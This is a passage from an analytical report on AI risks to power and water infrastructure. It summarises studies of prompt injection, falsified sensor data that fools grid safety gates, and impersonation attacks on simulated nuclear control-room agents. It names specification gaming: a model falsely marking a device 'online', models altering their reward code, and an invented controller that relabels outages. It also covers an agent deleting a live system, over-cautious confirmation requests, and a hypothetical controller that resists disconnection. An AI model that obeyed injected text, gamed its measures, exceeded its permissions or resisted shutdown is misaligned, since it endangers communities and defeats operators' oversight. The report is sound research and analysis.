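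Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a corporate network, not a power plant. It matters for infrastructure because earlier models got stuck in the office network part of Cooling Tower. The Astra models would probably get further in that part too, but Zero Energy doesn't test what they would do once they reached a controller.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching, which leaves the main doubt from June unresolved. An agent that takes five hours may be easy to catch if staff are watching, but many small water utilities have no one watching at night, and there it may be unstoppable.

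### Attempts, success and severity

The harm to expect from misuse in a year is roughly the product of three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average harm per success

Each kind of evidence informs only some of these quantities.

| Evidence | Attempts | Success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August advisory | Attackers are using AI on real PLCs | Some access to PLCs, no disruption reported | Nothing |
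| Water and UK attacks | Attackers want to disrupt utilities | Possible, with or without AI | Local and recoverable so far |
| Frenos tests | Nothing | Some models plan well | Nothing |
| Forescout and Booz Allen tests | Nothing | AI can disable or move equipment in a laboratory | Damage to a device, not to a community |
| AISI simulations | Nothing | High in an undefended office network, lower in the one OT test | Nothing |

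The evidence that AI can raise the number of attempts and their success rate is good and getting stronger. If AI tripled the number of attempts on small water utilities and raised the success rate from 10 to 15 percent, the expected harm would be four and a half times as large, even if each outage were no worse than before. That would mean many more boil-water notices, which is a serious problem but not a national catastrophe.

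The evidence is weakest on severity. None of these attacks or tests shows AI overcoming independent interlocks at a large plant and causing mass harm. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky warn that a broad attack on water systems could have consequences comparable to a public health crisis. AI might make such an attack more likely without overcoming those interlocks, by helping attackers disrupt many small utilities at once. Some 45,000 US water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. A utility that loses its pumps can borrow a crew or a tanker truck from the next town, but not if that town has lost its pumps too. The number of utilities that attackers can disrupt in the same week may therefore be a better early sign of catastrophic misuse than the sophistication of any single attack.

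## Attacks on the AI systems that operators use

If a utility already has an AI system that can operate equipment, an attacker may not need his own. He can manipulate or disable the utility's system instead, as with the falsified sensor that made a controller open a breaker.

Attacks on an operator's AI system don't fit neatly into misuse, misalignment or accident. A person intends the harm, but the harmful command comes from the operator's AI, with valid permissions. Staff who see only the command may conclude that the AI is defective or, if it has ignored its instructions, disobedient. In their advice on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners list manipulation separately from poor data and from models that become less accurate over time, but they give much the same consequences for all three, namely lower availability and risks to safety.

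The usual safeguards against misuse are also poorly suited to these attacks. Shah and colleagues propose to prevent misuse by blocking malicious users' access to dangerous capabilities. But a utility can't remove its controller's ability to open breakers, because that is the controller's job, and an attacker doesn't have to be a user of the controller to attack it.

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes them by the attacker's goal. In "misuse enablement", the attacker gets around a model's restrictions, for example to make a chatbot write attack code. This belongs with misuse, because the attacker wants the model's help. In an "integrity violation", the attacker makes a system work against its intended objectives, and in an "availability breakdown", the attacker stops other people from using it. The last two are attacks on an AI system, which the DHS guidelines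 also put in a separate category.

### False data, hidden instructions, persuasion and denial of service

An attacker can feed an AI system false data about the grid or plant. This attack can work even if the system's reasoning is faultless, and it can work on a simple controller as well as on an LLM. NIST describes a slow version that targets AI detectors used to find intruders in industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent plant data because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who corrupts the data during retraining can make the detector miss a later attack.

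Hidden instructions work differently from false readings. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority over the agent, but its text can still direct what the agent does. For example, a maintenance agent might read a trouble ticket in which a stranger has written that a manager already approved a change. If the agent obeys the note, it is following the stranger rather than its operator, whereas an agent that opens a breaker because of a false overload reading is still doing what its operator would want if the reading were true.

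LLMs are prone to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares an LLM to an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can coerce into using its powers for the outsider's benefit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC's view is that no product can remove the risk entirely, so an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

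An attacker can try to persuade an AI system over several turns without using hidden text, and no single message has to look alarming. The attacker talks to the system openly, perhaps posing as a manager or a supplier, and adjusts each message to the system's last response.

A denial-of-service attack makes the AI system slow or unavailable. The system itself takes no harmful action, and the harm depends on whether staff can do its work without it. Staff may mistake the attack for an ordinary outage.

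### When an agent and its checker share false evidence

Many designs for AI agents on the power grid include a safety gate, which is software that simulates each proposed action and blocks it if the simulated grid exceeds its limits. But if the agent and the gate rely on the same false information about the grid, the gate can approve an unsafe action. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026), Xia measured how often this happens.

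The test grid simulated a standard 123-bus feeder (a local network that carries power from a substation to customers) with 26 solar installations added. Operators sometimes cap solar output because too much of it raises the local voltage. Each of the 1,654 test cases was a request to raise some of these caps. About half of the requests were unsafe, meaning they would push the voltage somewhere on the feeder to more than 5 percent above its nominal value. Xia designed all the requests to fall close to that limit.

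The gate estimated the present voltages from grid sensors, reports from the solar sites and demand forecasts. It then added the voltage rise it predicted from the request and compared the total with the limit. It also ran standard tests for bad data. With data that had not been falsified, it approved only 3 percent of the unsafe requests.

Xia then simulated an attacker who controlled the reports from the solar sites and knew the operator's model of the grid. The gate now approved 95 percent of the unsafe requests. The feeder had few other sensors to check the solar sites' reports against, so the tests for bad data barely responded. The false reports were also subtle, typically changing no reported voltage by more than about half a percent.

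An invented example shows why such a small change matters. Say the true voltage is 1.042 times nominal and the request will add 0.012, bringing it to 1.054, over the limit of 1.050. If false reports lower the gate's estimate of the current voltage to 1.036, the gate predicts 1.048 and approves the request.

Xia's alternative gate also used readings from four customers' smart meters, which the attacker did not control. It added the expected rise directly to each reading, so in the example it would start from about 1.042 and reject the request. It could also apply part of the request first and check whether the voltage responded as predicted.

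| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests rejected with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| With a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| With a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| With a second query to the solar sites | 94% | 3% |
| With smart meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

Querying the solar sites again was almost useless because the attacker could repeat the same lies. Using the smart meters helped far more, but it also meant rejecting about a fifth of the safe requests. That share would be much lower in ordinary operation, where few requests come so close to the limit.

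The 3 percent figure is for an attacker who designed false data to fool the original gate. When Xia let the attacker adapt to the new gate, the gate at first approved 87 percent of unsafe requests, because it still predicted the voltage rise from the solar sites' reports. Xia changed it to use the caps that the operator had set instead, and the figure fell to 20 percent. The new gate is a large improvement, but its success rate depends on how much the attacker knows.

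Xia also put LLM agents in charge of the requests, using the Claude models Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. With no gate, false data did not lead the agents to commit any violations in 174 unsafe requests. They had access to the smart meters and usually chose to check them. A simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request.

Nothing required this caution, and added text could weaken it. When Xia included a note saying that verification was not required, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. In a later test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the improved gate as a tool, and did so in 93 and 100 percent of cases respectively. Requiring them to call it did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations were requests that the gate had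 wrongly passed.

The study covers one simulated feeder, one family of LLMs and an attacker with detailed inside knowledge. Its 95 percent failure rate therefore applies to borderline requests under a skilled attack, conditions a real utility might never face.

### Persuading a simulated control room

An attacker can feed a system false data about the physical world or use persuasion to influence its judgment about whom to obey. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on teams of AI agents running a simulated nuclear power plant. The same LLM filled all five roles on each team, including a senior operator with final command and a safety advisor.

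An AI attacker sent messages while posing as an outsider, a member of staff, a supplier or another AI agent. It had up to ten turns and received a short summary of the effect after each one. Rule-based software set how much authority each action needed and blocked some actions entirely. The attacker won if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, so the result did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the conversation.

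In the first experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each team. Lee and colleagues varied whether the plant started in normal operation or with a small coolant leak, and whether the team had extra guardrails and a safety advisor. They ran 574 sessions for each of two models. In the second experiment, they replayed 149 recorded sequences of messages to four models.

| Model | Safety function lost, new attacks | Safety function lost, replayed attacks |
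|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Not tested | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini against new attacks but slightly better against replayed ones. Part of the difference is probably because a recording can't respond to what the team does, though the researchers had also filtered the recorded sessions. Neither column gives a model's fixed failure rate. Impersonating someone in authority was the most effective strategy in the first experiment, succeeding in 37.8 percent of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 54.2 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5.

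The safety advisor's effect depended on the model. In normal operation with all guardrails on, adding an advisor cut GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 15 of 72 sessions to one. Claude Haiku 4.5's losses rose from 24 to 31, which could be chance, but the advisor clearly didn't help much. In the logs, the Haiku-based advisor approved many requests from fake authorities that the GPT-based advisor had vetoed. As with Xia's first gate, an advisor built on the same model as the operators may miss the same attacks they do.

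Of the 149 replayed sequences, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap, but the numbers are weaker evidence of that than they look. If the four models had failed independently at the rates in the table, about 55 sequences would have defeated at least one, and almost certainly none would have defeated all four. With only one run per model, some of the failures may also have been due to chance rather than lasting weaknesses.

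The plant was a simplified text simulation with 14 physical variables, and a set of rules stood in for the human who approves major actions. The experiments show that persuasion can get past an AI team's division of roles, but they don't measure the danger at any real reactor.

### What the attacks reveal about accidents and misalignment

Al-Refai and colleagues group faults, gaps in specifications and adversarial manipulation together as disturbances that a trustworthy agent should withstand. This makes sense for an engineer designing a backup, since some weaknesses can cause harm without an attacker. For example, when the utility's records put a solar unit on the wrong one of the feeder's three phases, Xia's first gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests, although every sensor reading was accurate. Even the improved gate approved 12 percent, because the smart meters' records contained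 the same mistake. Xia points out that the corrupted evidence doesn't show whether someone corrupted it on purpose.

The control-room teams may have a similar weakness. An agent that obeys a fake plant manager might also obey a real one who is mistaken. This is a reasonable guess, but *NRT-Bench* can't confirm it, because Lee and colleagues separately logged unsafe actions that occurred without an attacker and published no rate for them.

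In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) compared how often AI models chose unsafe actions with and without an attack. They gave three small open models routine tasks in running a communications network, such as diagnosing lost traffic. When the tickets, logs or messages contained hostile instructions, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5 percent of 240 trials. That was about 50 times the rate on ordinary tasks, where they did so in two of 120 trials, or 1.67 percent.

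Neither figure alone tells an operator how many unsafe actions to expect, because that also depends on how common attacks are:

P(unsafe) = P(attack) × P(unsafe, if attacked) + P(no attack) × P(unsafe, if not attacked)

If one of these agents handles 1,000 tickets a year and two are hostile, the formula gives fewer than two unsafe actions from attacks and about 17 from ordinary errors. If 100 are hostile, it gives about 82 from attacks and 15 from ordinary errors. The rate of ordinary errors is uncertain, since two failures in 120 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 6 percent. Shayoni and colleagues also wrote the ordinary tasks, and real tickets may be harder or easier.

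Attacks didn't always produce a higher violation rate than errors. In Xia's tests without a gate, wrong phase records led the three Claude models into violations in 5 of 69 unsafe requests. Under attack, with false data combined with the misleading note, the models committed violations in 3 of 87. These numbers are too small to show which danger is greater, and 5 in 69 isn't an ordinary failure rate, because Xia planted an error in every one of those cases.

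The link to misalignment is weaker because a hijacked agent gets its goal from the attacker's message. One could call every successful hijacking misalignment, since the agent literally pursues a goal that its developers and operators did not intend. But if that goal disappears when someone removes the message, there is little reason to think that the agent had it beforehand. NIST, NSA and CISA took a similar view in October when they excluded actions directed by an adversary from their definition of a control incident. The 37.5 percent of sessions that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost is therefore almost no evidence of how often it would endanger a plant unprompted.

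Attack experiments can still help to show how much damage a misaligned AI system could do if it turned against its operators. Shah and colleagues recommend control evaluations, in which researchers prompt or train a model to attempt harm and measure how far it gets. Xia's gate results partly serve this purpose, because the gate checks a request without regard to who or what proposed it. With unfalsified data, the first gate would stop 97 percent of these unsafe requests even if they came from a misaligned agent, provided that the agent didn't seek out the ones that the gate fails to stop.

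## Accident: AI that fails without an attacker or an unintended goal

An AI system can black out a district even if nobody has attacked it and it is pursuing the goal its operators chose. Such accidents can happen in several ways, some much easier to notice in advance than others.

### How accidents happen

The simplest cause of these accidents is wrong or missing information. Shah and colleagues point out that doctors often pass on important facts by word of mouth, so an AI system that has only digital records may lack them. Control rooms have the same problem. An operator may know from a phone call that a crew is working on a line, but if the maintenance database doesn't list the crew, an AI controller that relies only on that database could energize the line.

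A model can also receive accurate data and still give a wrong answer because conditions are unlike those in its training data. A demand forecaster trained on mild winters has few examples of how people heat their homes in a deep freeze, so it may predict far too little demand on the morning when an error does the most harm. This mismatch can also develop gradually, which is called drift. A forecaster may be accurate when a utility installs it, then slowly get worse as residents buy heat pumps and electric cars. Because no single day looks wrong, *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous monitoring.

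An agent can misread an instruction. For example, an engineer might ask it to raise the load at a substation *to* 50 megawatts, and the agent might raise it *by* 50 megawatts instead.

Excessive permissions and trust let such errors spread. An agent that plans pump maintenance only needs to read the pump schedule. If it can also edit the schedule, a misunderstanding can stop a pump. An engineer who would check a colleague's figure may accept an agent's figure unchecked because the report looks thorough.

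Components that each work correctly can also cause harm together. A leak detector might close a valve because the flow is unusually high, while a controller speeds up a pump because the pressure is low. Open hydrants at a large fire could produce both readings, and the detector would then cut off the water that the pump was supplying.

### Tests of AI agents on grid tasks

AI agents make fewer numerical errors on grid tasks when ordinary engineering software, known as a solver, does the calculations. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) connected six LLMs to a solver and asked for the cheapest workable generator schedule on a standard 118-bus test network, and all six had a 100 percent success rate. The system also checks that the solver reached a solution and that power entering and leaving the network balances. These checks catch failed calculations but would not catch a correct calculation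 of the wrong problem, such as when an agent changes a value "by" an amount instead of "to" that amount.

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested a separate system with a similar name that assesses whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid. On 50 requests, the model DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, 84 percent of the time. It correctly handled all 15 requests with missing details, but only 11 of 16 complete requests and two of four edge cases, such as a nonexistent bus. It also passed 49 of 56 scenarios in a second set.

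Most of the errors on complete requests and edge cases came from excessive caution. The system asked for confirmation it didn't need, which wastes time but doesn't endanger equipment. An earlier version, which handled only two of the 15 incomplete requests correctly, had a more dangerous known fault. It filled in missing details with assumptions and ran the study anyway. Shamseldein corrected this by adding a fixed rule, outside the LLM, that makes the system ask for missing details.

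The most striking error came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, which gave about 127 megawatts as the largest load that one bus could take, without running a calculation. The solver's result was 3.9 megawatts. Shamseldein now sends such questions straight to the solver and adds a warning to figures in answers produced without an analysis tool. The warning system checks each answer as a whole, so it can miss an invented figure next to a calculated one. In a later test of eight capacity questions, neither DeepSeek model produced an invented figure even without these protections, but eight questions are too few to rule out a substantial error rate.

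*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, November 2026) tested agents that controlled devices directly, with no solver to check their choices. Nine models managed a simulated home before, during and after a power cut, with four hours' warning, one hour's or none. They had to charge the electric car in advance, keep critical devices running on stored power, and restore everything afterward. Half of the 810 trials used the researchers' own prompt, and half used one that an automated tool had rewritten to improve performance.

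| Model | Faults fixed, original prompt | Critical demand met, original prompt | Critical demand met, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 96% | 93% | 77% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 94% | 84% | 62% |
| gemma-4-31b | 82% | 96% | 88% |
| gpt-5-mini | 81% | 96% | 85% |
| gemma-4-26b-a4b | 76% | 93% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 95% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37% | 92% | 94% |
| mistral-small-3.2-24b | 30% | 93% | 91% |
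| gpt-5-nano | 20% | 93% | 89% |

None of these was among the most capable models of late 2026, which would probably do better. But a home may lose its internet connection in a power cut, so a small model that runs locally could be the only one available.

The rewritten prompt made six of the models save more of the car's battery and supply less power to critical devices. That might suit a family about to evacuate, but it would endanger someone who depends on a medical device.

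Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez sorted the failures into six groups:

- Inaction: a model recognized that the car needed charging but did nothing, wrongly believing that it had no tool for the job.
- Assumptions: a model trusted its own earlier notes instead of checking a device's history.
- Incorrect context: a model applied a rule for the outage after power had returned, and left the car uncharged.
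- Tool navigation: a model repeatedly called a tool that did not exist or sent it the wrong type of data.
- Role drift: a model treated a disaster alert as a software bug and began writing a bug report.
- Safety concerns: a model switched off a refrigerator labeled as critical.

The last group also includes a case that may not be an accident. After the outage, gpt-5-mini could not reconnect a smart plug, so it published a message marking the plug as "online" and later cited that status as proof of the repair. This was an error if the message was meant to wake the plug, but specification gaming, and therefore misalignment, if it was meant to make the repair look complete. A single trial is not enough to tell which it was.

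The table shows which of these errors would matter physically and what might stop them.

| Error | Physical effect | Would a solver or interlock catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented capacity of 127 megawatts | Dangerous voltages or overloads if a utility relied on it | Yes, if someone runs the solver before approving the connection |
| Study run on assumed details | Possible approval of an unsafe connection | No, because the solver accepts the assumptions |
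| Needless request for confirmation | None beyond delay | No need |
| Wrong type of data sent to a tool | Delay | The tool itself rejects it |
| Refrigerator switched off | Spoiled food; worse for a medical device | No, because switching it off is electrically safe |
| Dead device marked "online" | Late repair; other software acts on a false status | Only a check that reads the device independently |

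Behavior that has little effect on the grid in one home could do serious harm if many homes did the same. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rewarded agents for charging the car before an outage, which is sensible for a single household. But if 100,000 agents responded to the same wildfire alert by each drawing an extra 7 kilowatts, they would add 700 megawatts of demand to a grid that might already be in trouble. The study tested one home at a time, so its scores don't measure this danger.

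### Outages involving AI tools

Some of the best-documented outages involving AI agents happened at software companies, which already let coding agents change live systems. In December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed employees, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes without oversight and that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment.

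Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions.

If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent made a poor choice by deleting a live environment, and its permissions were also poor because they let it do so without a second person's approval. Correcting either would have prevented the outage. The Decoder reports that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents. Amazon is right that a person could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't show whether a competent engineer would have chosen to delete the environment.

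The evidence is less clear for a series of outages at Amazon's online store in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that a user error caused it and Amazon's systems let the effects spread. Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting a mistake or playing down an embarrassing finding.

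In November 2026, Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in quick succession. The outages raised fears about AI, but *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported that they probably weren't connected. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), banks and the NSA reportedly traced outages to hurried patches for security flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also describes AI's role as indirect.

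On that account, the AI found flaws as intended, and people caused the failures by rushing the repairs. These outages would count as AI accidents only if an AI error had also contributed, such as a mistake in a patch it wrote. They are still a warning for owners of OT, who normally test a patch and plan for it weeks ahead. If AI finds flaws faster than owners can test and plan for patches, they will have to choose between leaving equipment exposed and risking an outage.

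### The Iberian blackout

None of these reports describes a loss of power or water. However, Xiao and colleagues partly blame AI for one of Europe's worst blackouts, which hit mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. They write that AI systems designed for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning and became "effectively unresponsive" when operators most needed them. They attribute these failures to inadequate data about fast disturbances and objectives that gave too little weight to stability.

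In March, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the official findings of an investigation by a 49-member expert panel. The panel found that a combination of factors, rather than a single cause, let the voltage rise out of control.

Grid operators hold voltage down partly by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. In Spain, much of the equipment for this was unavailable or ineffective. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and conventional plants gave too little support. The grid also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand and had disconnected some earlier, when oscillations on the grid lowered the voltage. The measures that damped the oscillations also raised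 the voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the final sequence in a media briefing. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada. Groups producing 727 and 928 megawatts disconnected within the next 20 seconds. When generators shut down, they also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more of them disconnected. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

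The first three groups produced about 2,000 megawatts, or 8 percent of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost, according to Digital Substation. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The official account does not support the claim about AI. ENTSO-E's list of causes includes no AI system, and the panel's recommendations cover areas such as voltage control, protection settings and restoration. Xiao and colleagues don't say which AI systems they mean, who ran them or what warning the systems should have given. They cite an article about Portugal's health service, a general paper on blackouts and a market-research note, but not the official investigation.

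An AI forecasting tool may have failed to provide an earlier warning that might have given staff time to connect more reactors. But that would make it a failed safeguard, not the cause of the voltage rise. The investigation also undercuts another popular explanation. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes that many commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. The panel found that even much more inertia would not have kept the grid synchronized.

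### Whether an accident could be catastrophic

Shah and colleagues consider AI mistakes significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause harm on the scale of humanity. They expect safety engineering to work about as well against AI mistakes as it has against human ones, and defenses built to withstand attackers should also stop unintended harm. They see two main exceptions: an AI system doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without realizing it, and military competition might push countries to deploy AI even when the stakes are extreme.

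Safety engineers reply that small errors can become large ones in a tightly coupled system, where each failure quickly triggers the next and people have little time to intervene. The Iberian blackout is an example, although AI did not cause it. A local problem brought down two countries' grids in less than half a minute. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which made the collapse worse, and the emergency plan activated but was designed for a different kind of failure.

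AI could make such systems harder to predict. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, discusses a proposal to make AI agents the first responders to outages. He argues that this amounts to automating a control system, and that AI agents are probably the most complex software ever built. Engineers can test an agent on thousands of outages and still miss the combination of conditions that causes a serious failure. The Iberian collapse was the first of its kind in Europe, so a test based on past blackouts would not have included it.

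The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because even a two-country blackout is far below DeepMind's threshold if it ends within a day. To reach that threshold, an AI accident at a utility would probably have to prevent recovery, for instance by destroying equipment across a continent when replacements take months. Independent interlocks make that unlikely, and none of the tests or outages comes close to that outcome.

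But DeepMind's comparison with human mistakes has a weakness, because copies of one model might make the same error at the same time, which tired operators at different utilities rarely do. If a hundred utilities installed the same faulty update, they could all fail in the same cold snap. Shah and colleagues recommend deploying AI in stages, which would help because a vendor that updated one utility first might discover the fault before updating the other 99.

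## Misalignment: AI agents that pursue unintended goals

A vendor can withdraw a faulty update once someone finds the fault, but an unintended goal can be harder to find because the AI system may be working skillfully and scoring well on every measure its owner checks. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes misaligned behavior as unintended but competent. He compares it to a heat-seeking missile that follows the wrong target, not to a nuclear plant that melts down.

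### How training and instructions go wrong

Training a controller to serve customers well requires a number that a computer can calculate, so developers choose a measure that usually improves when service does. Training then strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, including behavior that improves the measure without improving the service. Specification gaming arises this way, even if the system doesn't understand that it is cheating. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no stand-in measure is immune to gaming. The proof doesn't show that any particular controller will find a way to game its measure.

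A written instruction can leave the same kind of gap. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes gaming that a model learns in training from gaming in deployment, when the model exploits a flaw in the task it has just received. The paper tests for the second kind in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. A utility could encounter this problem on an agent's first day. If a manager tells the agent to close every maintenance ticket by Friday, the agent might close tickets for pumps that nobody has repaired.

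Goal misgeneralization can happen even if the measure is sound. Suppose developers train a controller to keep a tank full, and the level sensor is accurate in every training run. "Keep the tank full" and "keep the reading high" then earn identical scores, so the scores can't determine which goal the controller learns. The difference may appear only after deployment, for example when the utility lets the controller recalibrate the sensor.

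The two problems can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes software and earns a reward for each change that human reviewers accept. It acquires the goal of getting changes accepted, which during training looks much like the goal of writing good code. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and less supervision. It then slips in a security hole that lets it install later changes without review.

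That story is invented, but in experiments, models have progressed from minor to serious gaming. Shah and colleagues describe work by Denison and colleagues in which models that had learned small tricks, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to alter the code that calculated their own reward. *SpecBench* summarizes another experiment, in which including 1 percent cheating examples in an early stage of training was enough to cause severe cheating in a later one.

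### A controller that relabels outages

An invented example shows how a score and the operator's interests can come apart. A utility trains a controller to restore power after faults and to keep the outage log. Because planned maintenance prevents later faults, the utility doesn't want to discourage it, so it penalizes only unplanned outages:

score = −(minutes logged as unplanned)

The operator's real loss depends on what happened, whatever the log says. A minute without power because of a fault counts in full. A minute of genuine maintenance counts half, because customers had notice:

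real loss = fault minutes + 0.5 × genuine maintenance minutes

The district has 20 faults a year and 400 minutes of genuine maintenance. Under an honest policy, the controller logs every fault as unplanned. An emergency crew responds to each entry and restores power in 60 minutes.

Under a relabeling policy, the controller logs faults as maintenance whenever it can. The log accepts maintenance entries only in the daytime, when 15 of the 20 faults occur. No emergency crew comes for those 15, so each lasts 100 minutes.

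| | Honest policy | Relabeling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Faults logged as unplanned | 20 × 60 = 1,200 minutes | 5 × 60 = 300 minutes |
| Faults logged as maintenance | 0 | 15 × 100 = 1,500 minutes |
| Genuine maintenance | 400 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Score (higher is better) | −1,200 | −300 |
| Operator's real loss (lower is better) | 1,400 | 2,000 |

Relabeling cuts the controller's penalty by three quarters but makes the year 43 percent worse for the operator. Training could produce this policy without anything resembling a plan. Early on, the controller assigns labels more or less at random, the runs with more maintenance entries score higher, and training makes those entries more common.

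Penalizing logged maintenance at half the rate for faults, which is how the operator values it, would not fix this. The relabeling policy would score −1,250, still better than the honest policy's −1,400. The honest policy scores higher only if the penalty for a maintenance minute is more than 0.6 times the penalty for a fault minute, and a penalty that high gives the controller an incentive to skimp on genuine maintenance.

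It would work better if the controller did not label outages itself. The utility could measure outages with customers' meters and count one as planned only if customers had notice the day before. Even then, a controller that also sends the notices might warn every street every day, so that any outage would count as planned.

The relabeling shows up in the logs as a rise in maintenance from 400 minutes to 1,900. A manager who looked only at the score would think the year had been excellent.

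### The wrong town

Carlsmith uses another power grid example to separate ordinary misalignment from the kind he thinks could threaten humanity's future. Designers intend an AI system to send electricity to towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it serve only town A during certain storms. The system is misaligned and may do serious harm, especially if town B has a hospital. But once operators notice, they can take over the switches and send power to town B, and nothing in the example suggests that the system would interfere.

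The controller would be far more dangerous if it also sought power, meaning influence over people and resources. In Carlsmith's version, it might hack into other computers to get better at calculating how to supply town A, or resist efforts to take away its control of the grid. Operators would then face an opponent that responds to each countermeasure, unlike nuclear contamination, which Carlsmith notes is also hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

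Carlsmith expects the first kind of problem to lead to the second in sufficiently advanced systems. This hypothesis, called instrumental convergence, is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands its situation will tend to recognize that power is useful. A controller can't send electricity to town A if operators disconnect it, so it has a reason to avoid disconnection even if nobody trained it to value its own survival. Carlsmith cites a simple precedent from OpenAI, where AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although their rewards depended only on hiding and seeking.

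There are good reasons to doubt that an unintended goal automatically leads an AI to seek power. Carlsmith concedes that a controller could plan cleverly to favor town A without ever considering plans that involve seeking power. Developers will presumably train against any power-seeking they can see, which may also weaken the underlying tendency. Carlsmith replies that such a system would have to understand how useful power is and yet consistently pass over it, which he thinks would be hard to arrange. He also says this step is one of the most likely places for his abstract concepts to mislead. The game offers limited support for the link because its designers did nothing to discourage the players from grabbing blocks.

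A utility needs a different test for each problem. It could find the first by checking whether town B gets power in a simulated storm, but finding the second would require testing what the controller does when an operator overrides it.

### What a catastrophe would require

Carlsmith sets a threshold of more than $1 trillion in damage for high-impact power-seeking, and reserves "existential catastrophe" for outcomes such as the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Even at the lower threshold, a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe through infrastructure only if several conditions held together:

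1. It has an unintended goal that conflicts with people's interests in many situations, beyond one kind of storm.
2. It has access to equipment at enough utilities to do damage on that scale, or can obtain it.
3. It has the ability to plan and carry out the harm despite relays, interlocks and other independent protection.
4. It persists when people try to switch it off, retrain it or run the equipment by hand.
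5. People fail to detect the problem in time and then fail to recover.

The relabeling controller meets the first condition only weakly and has access to one district. It would stop when someone replaced it.

A misbehaving controller can persist without resisting its operators, since staff who can no longer run the pumps by hand may have to leave it in charge. The conditions can also occur together. An agent skilled enough to break into a second utility may also be able to hide the break-in, and a vendor that sells one model to a hundred utilities gives that model access to all of them without a break-in.

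Research supports some of these conditions better than others. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues considered specification gaming very common, but reported that nobody had yet seen goal misgeneralization produce a long-term goal. They were more uncertain about that step than about any other on the path to an AI system that deceives people to disempower them.

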